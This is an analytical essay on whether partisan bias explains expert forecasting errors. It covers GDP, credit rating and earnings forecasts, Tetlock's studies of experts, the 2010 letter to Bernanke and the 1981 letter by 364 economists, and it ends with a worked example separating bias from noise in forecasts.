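Kay and colleagues attribute the gap to beliefs about taxes. They used Google searches to measure when tax cuts were in the news and found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. Lakdawala, quoted in Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*, takes this as evidence that Republican economists "genuinely believe tax cuts boost growth more than Democratic economists do". On this account, the forecasters are sincerely applying a theory that may be wrong.

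The lack of a gap under Democratic presidents seems to support him, because party loyalty should make Republicans gloomier than Democrats when a Democrat is in office. Ordinary households do show that pattern. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which uses surveys spanning 12 presidential elections, reports that partisans' expectations for the national economy reverse sharply when the presidency changes parties, while their expectations for their own finances and jobs do not.

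Yet loyalty could produce the forecasters' pattern too, if Republican forecasters were also slightly more optimistic in general. Let a be the extra growth they predict whoever is president, and let b be the effect of loyalty, which widens the gap under a Republican and narrows it under a Democrat. The 2023 averages then require:

a + b = 0.44

a − b = 0.04

The solution is a = 0.24 and b = 0.20. Loyalty would have the same effect under every president, but under Democrats the Republicans' general optimism would cancel it out. Unlike the tax explanation, this one needs a reason for the general optimism, but the averages alone cannot rule this explanation out.

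The tax explanation has a problem too, because someone who thinks that tax cuts raise growth should also think that tax increases lower it. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama both raised taxes on high incomes, so Republican forecasters should at times have been gloomier than Democratic ones under those presidents. Perhaps they were, but for periods too short to affect the averages.

The timing of tax news also doesn't show whether forecasters are guided by economic theory or party loyalty, because tax cuts are usually in the news when Republicans are in power and promoting them. A better test would use tax cuts signed by a Democrat. In December 2010, for example, Obama extended his predecessor's income tax cuts and reduced payroll taxes. Forecasters who sincerely believe that tax cuts increase growth should have raised their growth forecasts, while those who mainly want Republican presidents to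 succeed would have had less reason to.

The forecasters were probably not just showing support for their party. Accuracy incentives narrowed partisan gaps in the American surveys, and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Partisan Bias in Economic Forecasts*, found the same among 1,162 participants during Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Professional forecasters already have financial incentives to be accurate, yet a partisan gap remains. But Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in a preliminary draft, note that economists also join the survey partly for prestige and marketing, and cite research showing that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity depart furthest from the consensus. An economist with a mostly Republican audience might gain from sounding more optimistic about a Republican president than they really are.

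On balance, the evidence slightly favours a difference in theory over a wish to see one's party do well. It is also little help in judging whether individual forecasters failed to learn, because they stayed in the survey for about six years on average, so many of them saw only one change of president.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Several agencies often rate the same company, so researchers can compare a Democrat and a Republican doing the same task at the same time. In *Partisan Professionals* (2019, published in the Journal of Finance in 2021), Kempf and Tsoutsoura matched 557 analysts at Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's to voter records. The analysts rated 1,984 American companies between 2000 and 2018.

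Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings by 0.013 notches more per quarter than other analysts rating the same company. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB to BB−. The average analyst changes a rating by about 0.12 notches a quarter, counting moves in either direction, so the partisan difference is about 11 percent of the average change. Over a four-year presidency, the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, which is equivalent to rating about one company in five a notch lower.

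The design rules out the possibility that Democratic analysts simply rate companies that do well under Democratic presidents. It also accounts for one party's analysts being stricter in general, since it measures only how their behaviour changes with the president. The effect was absent for companies whose business depends little on the economy. This suggests that analysts disagreed about the economy and applied their views to the companies it would affect, rather than marking everything down out of irritation.

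But their views of the economy may themselves have been partisan. In an online survey, analysts from the two parties assessed current economic conditions very differently, even though they had the same statistics. The effect on ratings was also 83 percent larger when the partisan gap in the public's views of the economy was one standard deviation wider. If analysts were only judging how policy affects credit risk, the effect should not depend on how divided the public is, unless the public is most divided when the parties' policies differ most.

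Kempf and Tsoutsoura reported in a column for VoxEU that analysts who did not support the president's party were less accurate. The column covers an earlier version of their study, with 449 analysts, and gives no figure for the difference. If the finding is correct, excessive pessimism among the president's opponents reduced accuracy more than any excessive optimism among his supporters. Kay and colleagues found the reverse for growth forecasts, where the president's supporters made the larger errors. Both studies are evidence that politics affects professional judgement, but they do not support a general rule about which partisans are less accurate.

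Investors did not seem to correct for the bias. After adjusting for market movements, a company's shares fell by about 1.9 percent in the three days around a downgrade, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura found little evidence that the fall was smaller when the analyst opposed the president. The downgrades may still have been unjustified, because even a mistaken one can hurt a company's shares by raising its borrowing costs.

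### Earnings forecasts

Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, report the largest partisan effects among financial professionals. They studied analysts who forecast companies' earnings per share. When an analyst and the company's chief executive belonged to different parties, the analyst's forecast was 9 to 10 percent lower, relative to the median forecast for that company and year. Duchin and Lee also describe these analysts' errors as 12 to 15 percent larger.

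When Duchin and Lee express forecasts in standard deviations, those by analysts from the other party are only about 0.04 standard deviations lower than those by analysts from the chief executive's own party. If forecasts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen analyst from the other party would give a lower forecast than a randomly chosen analyst from the chief executive's party about 51 times in 100.

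These two figures cannot both describe a typical company. If 0.04 standard deviations equals 9 percent of the median forecast, one standard deviation is more than twice the median. For a company expected to earn $2 a share, the spread of analysts' forecasts would have to be more than $4, but Duchin and Lee give an average spread of $0.24.

This is probably because percentages become huge when expected earnings are close to zero. An analyst who predicts zero earnings when the median forecast is 2 cents is 100 percent below the median, while one who predicts $4.90 when the median is $5 is only 2 percent below. A few companies with expected earnings near zero can therefore dominate the average percentage. The figure of 0.04 is a better guide to ordinary companies, although it may be somewhat too small because of analysts matched to the wrong voter records. Some such mistakes are likely because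 the forecasting database gives only each analyst's surname and initial, even though Duchin and Lee dropped analysts whose possible matches belonged to different parties.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. The estimated increase in error is 0.153, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to 0.32, so it just misses the usual standard of significance. Duchin and Lee's slides define the error as the distance between forecast and outcome, divided by the median forecast, so an increase of 0.15 means that the error grows by 15 percent of the median forecast. The error would be 15 percent larger than other analysts' only if those analysts missed, on average, by the whole median forecast. When Duchin and Lee compare the same analyst's forecasts for different companies, using only Democrats and Republicans, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

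They also ran a placebo test, replacing the current chief executive's party with the previous chief executive's, and found no significant effect. But the margin of error was about 20 percentage points, so the test would probably have missed a real effect of 9 percent.

Changes of chief executive provide more convincing evidence. When a new one took over, analysts from the other party lowered their forecasts by about 27 percent relative to their colleagues, and the two groups' forecasts had not been diverging beforehand. But this estimate uses the same percentage scale, and its interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

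Duchin and Lee's explanation does not require analysts to know a chief executive's politics. Suppose a Republican is president and a Democratic chief executive tells investors that both the economy and her company are struggling. A Republican analyst who thinks the economy is healthy will discount what she says about it and conclude that the company itself is to blame for its troubles. This inference is reasonable given his view of the economy. He may have formed that view for partisan reasons, but the forecast does not show whether he did.

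The researchers used a language model to classify statements from company calls and found reactions of this kind, though again only at the 10 percent significance level.

### Does party explain a third of analysts' disagreement?

Duchin and Lee also say that party accounts for about 32 percent of the variance in earnings forecasts, which would make politics a leading cause of disagreement. That is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the parties' average forecasts. If half the analysts belong to each party, each party's average would be 0.02 standard deviations from the overall average. Squaring 0.02 gives 0.0004, so party would account for 0.04 percent of the variance.

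The two calculations measure slightly different things. Party could raise Democrats' forecasts for some companies and lower them for others, for reasons unrelated to the chief executive, and only the 32 percent would include that effect. But most of the 32 percent probably comes from having so few analysts per company.

The calculation splits the variance in each company and year into two parts:

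total variance = variance between the party averages + variance within the parties

Duchin and Lee use one final forecast from each analyst. Suppose a company has one Democratic analyst, who predicts earnings of $2.00, and one Republican, who predicts $2.10. Each party's average is that analyst's forecast, so there is no variance within either party, and party "explains" 100 percent of the disagreement. Any other trait that differed between the two analysts, such as handedness, would also explain 100 percent.

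With more analysts the problem shrinks, but slowly. If party has no effect on forecasts and both parties are present among n analysts, the expected share is 1/(n − 1). If all the analysts belong to one party, the share is zero. The last column combines the two cases, assuming that each analyst is equally likely to belong to either party:

| Number of analysts | Chance that both parties are present | Expected share if they are | Expected share overall |
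|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 | 94% | 25% | 23% |
| 6 | 97% | 20% | 19% |

In Duchin and Lee's data, the average company has 2.0 matched analysts in a given year, and the median is one. A company with only one analyst has no disagreement to divide. Duchin and Lee could measure the spread of forecasts for about 6,900 of their 18,001 combinations of company and year. If those are the combinations with at least two analysts, they average about 3.6 analysts each. According to the table, the share would then be roughly a third even if party had no effect.

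The reported shares for the four decades since 1990 range from 31 to 34 percent. Duchin and Lee take this stability as a sign that partisan differences persist, but even without such differences, the shares would stay about the same if the number of analysts per company did not change much. They could check by shuffling the party labels among each company's analysts many times and recalculating the share each time. Only the amount by which the real share exceeded the shuffled ones would be evidence of a partisan effect.

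Growth forecasts give a more realistic estimate of how much party explains, because each survey includes many forecasters. The forecasts in Kay and colleagues' draft have a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the parties were 0.41 points apart under Republican presidents. A gap that size between two equal groups would account for about 4 percent of the variance. The true share within a single month is probably somewhat higher, since part of the total variance reflects changes in the economy over time. It is still close to the 6 percent that Ditto and colleagues found for partisan bias among the public.

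### Central banks, governments and political scientists

Comparing Democratic with Republican forecasters cannot reveal a political mistake that both make. *Inflated Expectations* (Gandrud and Grafström, 2015) found what looks like such a mistake in the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the officials who set interest rates. From the 1970s to 2007, the forecasts were on average about 11 percent too low under Republican presidents and about 13 percent too high under Democratic ones. If actual inflation was 3 percent, the staff would have predicted about 2.7 percent under a Republican and 3.4 percent under a Democrat.

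Gandrud and Grafström attribute the staff's bias to economists' long-standing rule of thumb that Democratic governments accept more inflation in return for lower unemployment, and Republican governments do the opposite. The parties' actual policies differed less than this rule implies, so staff who relied on it made errors in a predictable direction. Gandrud and Grafström also found that the bias lasted throughout presidents' terms. If the staff had been trying to help one party win elections, the bias should have been concentrated before elections.

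The staff's politics make partisan motivation an even less likely explanation for the errors. Research cited by Kay and colleagues found that Federal Reserve economists are more often Democrats than Republicans, yet the staff overestimated inflation under Democratic presidents. The main weakness of this finding is that only two Democrats, Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton, held office between 1970 and 2007, so anything else that made inflation hard to predict during their terms could look like an effect of their party. If Gandrud and Grafström are right, though, a mistaken theory about politics kept expert forecasts wrong for decades without anyone wanting a particular answer. Averaging the forecasts of people who all relied on that theory would not have corrected the error.

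Governments have more obvious reasons to publish inaccurate forecasts. In *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Cipullo and Reslow (2022) found that governments release over-optimistic growth forecasts before elections, which they explain as an attempt to improve their chances of winning. Kay and colleagues' draft reviews similar findings. European governments' forecasts were especially optimistic when budget deficits were close to the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP, and private forecasters were less prone to this optimism. Evidence on American states is mixed. One study found that their revenue forecasts were only about half a percent too low, with no systematic link to politics, while another found substantial bias in spending forecasts around elections.

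Such errors favour the party in power, but they are weak evidence of motivated reasoning. A finance ministry can publish a forecast its own economists do not believe, and forecasts that become more optimistic just before each election look more like strategy than sincere mistakes.

Presidential elections should be a good test of partisan error because political scientists regularly predict the vote shares, but researchers would also need to know which candidate each forecaster wanted to win. Many political scientists also use statistical models built on economic growth and the president's approval rating, which leave little room for their preferences to affect the forecast once the model is fixed. For political events in general, Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert predictions found that whether experts were on the left or the right made little difference to their accuracy.

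## Why do experts keep a view after events go against it?

A wrong forecast becomes a persistent error only if the forecaster keeps the same view after seeing the outcome. Philip Tetlock could observe this because he scored experts' predictions and later asked them to explain the ones that had failed. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Twenty years of scored forecasts

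Tetlock recruited 284 experts from universities, government and think tanks. Over about twenty years they made some 82,000 forecasts, according to Herder, a bookseller. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes a typical question. An expert might divide ten points among three ranges for a country's economic growth (below 1.75 percent, 1.75 to 3.25 percent, and above 3.25 percent) to show how likely she thought each was.

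Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated expert's probabilities match how often things happen, so about 70 percent of the events she calls 70 percent likely occur. An expert who discriminates well gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Both are parts of the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions splits like this:

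Brier score = f(1 − f) + calibration error − discrimination

Here f is the share of all events that happen. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability an expert gives and how often the events she gave that probability happen. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and f.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened only about 70 percent of the time. Suppose an expert gives a 90 percent chance to ten events, of which seven happen, and a 10 percent chance to ten others, of which three happen. Half of the events happen, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. Adding her calibration error, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and subtracting her discrimination, (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same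 as if she had said 50 percent every time. She does know something about which events will happen, but her overconfidence cancels the benefit. If she had said 70 and 30 percent, she would have had a better score of 0.21.

Tetlock's experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they were less accurate than a simple rule that the recent past would continue, and less accurate still than statistical models. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. In their defence, Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the questions were hard and included no silly options for an expert to rule out. Collins also notes that the experts were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads, and faced no public embarrassment if they were wrong.

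In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock reports that thinking style predicted accuracy much better than politics did. He describes two styles, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing", work within one tradition and apply its formulas to problems that may not suit them. Foxes "know many little things", draw on several traditions and accept that some questions stay ambiguous. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination. *Predicting progress* describes a later three-year tournament with 520 participants, in which political ideology was also of limited help in predicting who would be accurate.

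This result shows only that neither side was much worse than the other. It is sometimes cited as evidence that partisanship does not matter, but experts on the left and the right could have been equally partisan in opposite directions. The strength of an expert's politics is more informative than the direction. Tetlock found that the worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views who were making long-term predictions in their own field. Partisanship could explain this, but so could honest overconfidence in a theory, since people with one big idea often hold extreme views because of it.

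Hedgehogs had different big ideas and made different mistakes, so many of their errors cancelled out when their forecasts were averaged. That average was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70 percent of individual foxes.

### What experts said when they were wrong

Some experts did not notice that they had been wrong. Many remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and hedgehogs were more prone to this than foxes. Experts who did accept that a forecast had failed usually had a reason why it shouldn't count against them. Four replies were common:

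- **It almost happened.** In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted the break-up of Canada could say that he had nearly been right.
- **The timing was off.** When American troops failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, some supporters of the invasion asked for patience, because the weapons would still turn up.
- **An outside shock intervened.** The forecast assumed that other things would stay the same, and they did not.
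- **It was the right mistake.** Other supporters of the invasion said that, given what anyone knew in 2003, it was safer to overestimate Saddam Hussein's weapons than to underestimate them.

Tetlock accepts that any of these four replies may be true in a particular case, and that many political disputes depend on what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody can observe. The Quebec vote, for example, was close, and an expert who had given independence a 55 percent chance had not made much of a mistake.

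The "right mistake" reply can also be sound, though it justifies less than people who use it tend to think. If ignoring a real arsenal would do nine times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an arsenal is above 10 percent. A government could therefore be justified in acting on weak evidence, but that does not justify an analyst in telling it that the chance was 90 percent.

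Tetlock tried to allow for such replies by adjusting the scores, for example by giving credit for erring on the safe side. Collins reports that no adjustment closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. The timing defence also fails for hedgehogs as a group. They disagreed about where the world was heading, so only a few of them could turn out to be right in the long run.

Many experts used the near-miss defence to excuse their own failures, but almost none used it to excuse a rival's. If the close vote in Quebec partly excuses the expert who predicted independence, it should also count against the one who was 95 percent sure that Canada would stay together. Both experts know how close the vote was, so this double standard is harder than most to explain by honest differences in prior belief.

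Tetlock found another double standard when he asked experts to assess imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives. They found more fault with the research when it undermined their own reading of Soviet history. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because experts reasoning honestly from their prior beliefs could also be more skeptical of research that contradicts them. That could also explain the result of the capital punishment experiment.

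In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, liberals feared Ronald Reagan would push the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Nobody foresaw how radical the reforms would be, yet nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for instance, said afterwards that American pressure had forced the change.

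### How far experts changed their minds

Explanations of this kind do not show whether an expert has privately learned something. To measure that, Tetlock asked experts in advance how sure they were of their own view, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate from those answers how much the outcome should have changed each expert's mind.

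Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her theory. She gives a reform a 20 percent chance of happening if she is right and 60 percent if her rivals are. The reform happens. Her odds of being right should drop from 4:1 to 4:3, which means her confidence should fall 23 points, to 57 percent. When events surprised them, foxes made about 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs about 19 percent. In this example, a typical fox would end at about 66 percent and a typical hedgehog at about 76. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after an outcome that counted against them.

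This shortfall is better evidence of persistent error than a failed forecast. The calculation already includes each expert's prior, so a strong prior can't justify the shortfall. However, it does not establish a motive, since people's general caution about revising beliefs would produce some of it.

Another reason for the shortfall, according to Collins, is that without prompting, few experts considered how likely an outcome would be if they were wrong. An expert who considers only her own theory will see that the reform was unlikely but not impossible, and will miss that her rivals' theory made it three times as likely as hers did. She could make this mistake even if she didn't care which theory was right.

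Concern for public reputation cannot explain much of the shortfall either, since the experts' answers were confidential, though they may still have wanted to protect their self-image. Outside the study, experts face greater pressure and have more help in resisting the evidence. Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement whose members help them come up with excuses.

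The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on different grounds. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he argued that they do best at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to GDP if the government adopts a large stimulus. These are the forecasts governments most need and the hardest to check, because nobody sees what the economy would have done without the stimulus. Economists have made conditional forecasts in two well-known public letters, one against a policy that the right disliked and the other against a Conservative government.

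### The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010, the Federal Reserve was about to buy bonds on a large scale to lower interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Twenty-three economists, investors and writers asked its chairman, Ben Bernanke, to stop. They wrote in Economics21's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke* that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and would not increase employment. Bernanke went ahead, and four years later inflation was still low.

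For *Fed critics say '10 letter warning inflation still right* (2014), Bloomberg interviewed nine signers of the letter, and all who commented stood by it. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to its use of the word "risk" and its lack of a date. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said inflation would rise above 2 percent, though he didn't know when. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street and not necessarily in the shops.

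Ferguson's reply is correct about the wording, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to test. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90. Suppose a signer was 80 percent sure of the theory behind the letter, and his critics' theory implied a 5 percent chance of high inflation within four years. If he meant that his own theory implied a 30 percent chance, four years without inflation should lower his confidence only to 75 percent. If he meant an 80 percent chance, it should fall to 46 percent. A forecaster who gives no number can choose the smaller one afterwards, perhaps without realising it.

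Holtz-Eakin's reply is the timing defence, but any prediction of inflation without a date will eventually come true. American inflation did reach 9 percent in 2022, but by then there had been a pandemic, a war in Ukraine and much larger bond purchases.

The signers' politics make a partisan motive plausible. Wilson (2010), in *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of the signers had close ties to the Republican party, and the president at the time was a Democrat. The economist David Blanchflower called the letter "dangerous politics", according to Dartmouth's *Blanchflower calls letter to Bernanke dangerous politics* (2010). But Wilson adds that a Republican had appointed Bernanke to the Federal Reserve's board, and that many of the economists who signed were specialists in banking and monetary policy. A better test would compare the letter with what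 the same people had said about the Federal Reserve's first bond purchases, which began in 2008 under George W. Bush. That test would still be imperfect, because people could honestly have accepted measures during the financial panic of 2008 that they would later oppose.

Sincere belief in a theory can explain why the signers forecast inflation. Many economists think that creating a lot of money eventually raises prices. Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014) gives two reasons why that did not happen: the Federal Reserve paid banks more interest on their reserves than they could earn on short-term government debt, and people expected inflation to stay low. The Federal Reserve had been paying that interest since 2008, so the signers could not blame an outside shock. Someone who sincerely held the theory should at least have changed his mind about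 when it applies.

Poor incentives don't explain the persistence of every signer. Some managed large investment funds, and an investor who wrongly expects inflation can lose a lot of money by avoiding government bonds. Bloomberg called these bonds one of the best trades of the period.

Concern for reputation fits the replies best. Ferguson defended the letter's wording, a point that has little to do with how money affects prices. The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right* emphasized the claim that bond purchases could not cure the economy, which was much harder to disprove than the warning about inflation. The fund manager Cliff Asness, who had declined to talk to Bloomberg, complained in RealClearMarkets' *The Inflation Imputation* (2014) that reporters wanted "a blanket admission of error" and had already decided to mock the signers. He acknowledged that the inflation had not arrived. More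 than seven years after the letter, a critic wrote in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* that he knew of no apology from any signer. People who expect ridicule have a reason to concede as little as possible, whatever they privately believe, so the replies are weak evidence about the signers' judgement.

### The 364 economists and the 1981 budget

In March 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government raised taxes during a deep recession to reduce its borrowing and bring down inflation. Two Cambridge economists, Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, had planned to send a letter of protest to The Times. In *The 1981 statement by 364 economists*, Neild recalls that the plan grew into a statement with 364 signatures. The economists denied that reducing demand would bring inflation under control. They also warned that the government's policies would "deepen the depression" and threaten political stability, as The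 Guardian's *A letter 36 years ago* (2006) recounts.

The 364 economists published their statement at almost exactly the moment the recession reached its lowest point. Wood (2006) argues in *364 Economists on Economic Policy* that events refuted them, since inflation fell and the economy began to grow. The rest of their record is better, because unemployment kept rising for about five years and riots broke out in Brixton within a fortnight of the statement and in Liverpool that summer, though people disagree about how far the economy was to blame for the riots.

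Many of the signers still said 25 years later that they had been right. In the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *It was bold, it was brutal, but who was proved right in 1981?*, Hahn says it was reasonable to oppose budget cuts when unemployment was high and rising. He credits the "tolerance of the British working class" with preventing the strife he had feared, an argument close to the outside-shock defence.

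The people who refused to recant were less clearly wrong than those in the American case. An economy can grow after a bad budget and still be poorer than it would have been after a better one. Stephen Nickell, who signed the statement and later joined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, defended it in 2006. Congdon (2006), in *The 364 Economists and the 1981 Budget*, replied that Nickell's argument was wrong. If two economists can still disagree about the budget's effects after 25 years of data, a signer could reasonably have changed his mind very little.

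A partisan motive is also harder to establish. Hahn and Neild addressed their covering letter to economists "whatever their politics", according to The Press (1981), a New Zealand newspaper. The signers included most of the government's former chief economic advisers and Mervyn King, a future governor of the Bank of England. Some signers later wrote for or advised the Institute of Economic Affairs, which favours free markets and published a book criticising the statement. Because the statement attacked a Conservative government, it would naturally have attracted that government's opponents, but it evidently attracted other people too.

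Even the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *How 364 economists got it totally wrong*, which is hostile to the economists, attributes their error to theory. It says the signers believed the Keynesian consensus of the time and taught it to nearly every undergraduate, from textbooks that ignored the alternatives. According to that theory, raising taxes in a recession makes the recession worse. Their shared belief in it explains both the forecast and why so many people made the same one.

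Reputation probably mattered afterwards. Hahn and Neild had urged their colleagues to speak up for the sake of "the profession" as well as the country. The Guardian reports that Conservatives then used the timing of the recovery to turn the signers into laughing stocks, and that this hastened the decline of Keynesian economics. Recanting would have meant conceding much more than one forecast. But Hahn and Neild were still defending or reconsidering the statement in old age, when they had no careers to protect. Neild, writing at 87, called his memories "clear but of course subjective". His caution was sensible, since many of Tetlock's experts misremembered forecasts from a few years earlier.

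Both letters are famous because they seemed to fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts refuse to change their minds. An economist who signed a letter, noticed that it was wrong and quietly taught something different the next year would attract little attention.

### How can an error last without a partisan motive?

The 1981 dispute shows how little a single episode may teach. Suppose an economist is 95 percent sure of a theory, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that the theory is false. Each major test of it is ambiguous, and the result is only 1.25 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. She weighs every result correctly. Her odds after n tests are

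19 × 0.8ⁿ

After 13 tests the odds are still slightly above even, and they fall below even only after the fourteenth. If a government tries something comparable every five years, 14 tests take 70 years, which is longer than the expert's career.

*Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) describes how a whole profession can fail to correct an error, even though younger economists can begin with more open minds. In the paper's model, a field has two paradigms, or general theories that guide research, and one describes reality better than the other. Senior scientists decide who gets tenure and somewhat favour candidates who share their paradigm. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, calls this favouritism well documented. The field's power is the chance that an unbiased committee would deny tenure to a follower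 of the false paradigm because of the evidence.

Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that power is 10 percent and that 20 percent of the senior scientists and 20 of the 100 candidates for tenure hold the better theory. One randomly chosen senior scientist judges each candidate and turns down half of the otherwise acceptable candidates from the other camp.

- A candidate with the better theory has a 20 percent chance of a friendly judge, who accepts her, and an 80 percent chance of an unfriendly one, who accepts her half the time. Her overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, so about 12 of the 20 get tenure.
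- A candidate with the false theory passes the test of evidence 90 percent of the time and usually has a friendly judge. His overall chance is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 81 percent, so about 65 of the 80 get tenure.

Only 12 of the 77 new professors, about 16 percent, hold the better theory, down from 20 percent in the older generation. If students adopt their teachers' theories, the better theory will gradually disappear. With power of 40 percent, only about 43 followers of the false theory would get tenure, and the better theory's share would rise to about 22 percent. In this example, power has to be above one third for the better theory's share to grow.

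The favouritism in this model can come from honest judgement, since a professor who thinks a theory is wrong will tend to think less of the people who use it. It could also come from partisan motives, if professors prefer candidates who share their politics. Akerlof and Michaillat mention bloodletting in the nineteenth century and radical mastectomy in the twentieth as cases where medicine may have kept a worse practice through such favouritism. But the model shows only that such a trap is possible. Nobody has measured the power of economics or political science, so we don't know whether either field is in one.

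There is better data on how senior scientists affect their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened after eminent life scientists died early. Such deaths are rarely related to the state of a field, so they probably caused the changes that followed. An earlier version of the study covered 452 scientists. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while other scientists published 8.6 percent more. An unusually large share of these other scientists' papers became highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field.

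Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to stay at the top of their fields "a bit too long". Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive, and they mostly move into fields less hostile to outside ideas. These were life scientists, so party politics is an unlikely explanation. The study does not show that the stars were wrong, because newcomers can take a field in a new direction without refuting anyone. The increase of 8.6 percent is also modest. The study is good evidence that eminent people affect which ideas others pursue, but weak evidence about how long false beliefs last.

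### Does keeping score change minds?

If experts stay wrong partly because they never consider the alternatives, making them do so might help. Tetlock tried this with scenario exercises, in which experts imagined many ways that events might unfold and gave each a probability. In one exercise on whether Quebec would leave Canada, the probabilities should have added up to 1 but came to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, the more open-minded experts. The exercise confused the foxes, and even after they adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs mostly rejected scenarios that did not fit their theories, and their accuracy did not change.

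In a forecasting tournament, participants have to state a probability and then see how it scored. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) examined whether this also moderates people's political attitudes. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), explains why it might. People are likely to take sides over a claim that Donald Trump will either cause a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. Someone who has to put a number on each outcome, and will lose points for exaggerating, has a reason to look for evidence on both sides.

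The forecasting tournament lasted two years and included questions about American domestic politics. According to Good Judgment's summary of the results, active participants had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not forecast. They also described both their own politics and their political opponents' views as more moderate.

These results are encouraging, but people who keep forecasting for two years may differ from those who don't. Dogmatic participants may have lost interest first, which would make the remaining forecasters look more moderate even if forecasting had changed nobody's views. Moderate views are also not always more accurate.

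The method also may not work on professional commentators, who have more to lose from a public score than volunteers do. Harford (2018) remarks in *Why good forecasters become better people* that people usually forget a commentator's bad forecasts, while one spectacular success can support a reputation for years. Commentators who benefit from this have little reason to enter a tournament that would record their failures as well as their successes.

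## How much expert error is bias and how much is noise?

Thousands of volunteers have entered tournaments in forecasting world events, though well-known commentators may avoid them. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research branch of the American intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of these tournaments, in which Tetlock and Mellers led a group called the Good Judgment Project. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the project's data to separate the sources of forecasters' errors, and concluded that noise reduced accuracy about twice as much as bias did.

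If the same were true of intellectuals, partisan bias could hardly be the main source of their errors. But the result depends on how bias and noise are defined, and a partisan error can count as either.

### Two tosses of a coin

Satopää and colleagues explain their terms with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability that both tosses come up heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25 percent.

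If she sees the first toss before she answers, she should say 0 percent after a tail and 50 percent after a head. Her forecasts vary from round to round, but they vary with the outcome, so the variation comes from information.

Suppose instead that she sees the first toss but wrongly thinks this coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. After a head she says 60 percent when she should say 50. Her average forecast is 30 percent, which is too high, so she is biased.

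Her forecasts become noisy if the researcher shows her the first toss and the toss of an unrelated coin, and she mistakes them for the two tosses that matter. She forecasts 100 percent when both are heads and 0 percent otherwise. Her average forecast is still 25 percent, so she has no bias, but she is reacting partly to the unrelated coin. The variance of her forecasts is 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 is information, measured by the covariance between her forecasts and the outcomes (how far the two move together), and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

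The Brier scores in each case follow from the rules of the game:

| | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks heads are 60% likely | 30% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the second toss | 25% | 0.250 |

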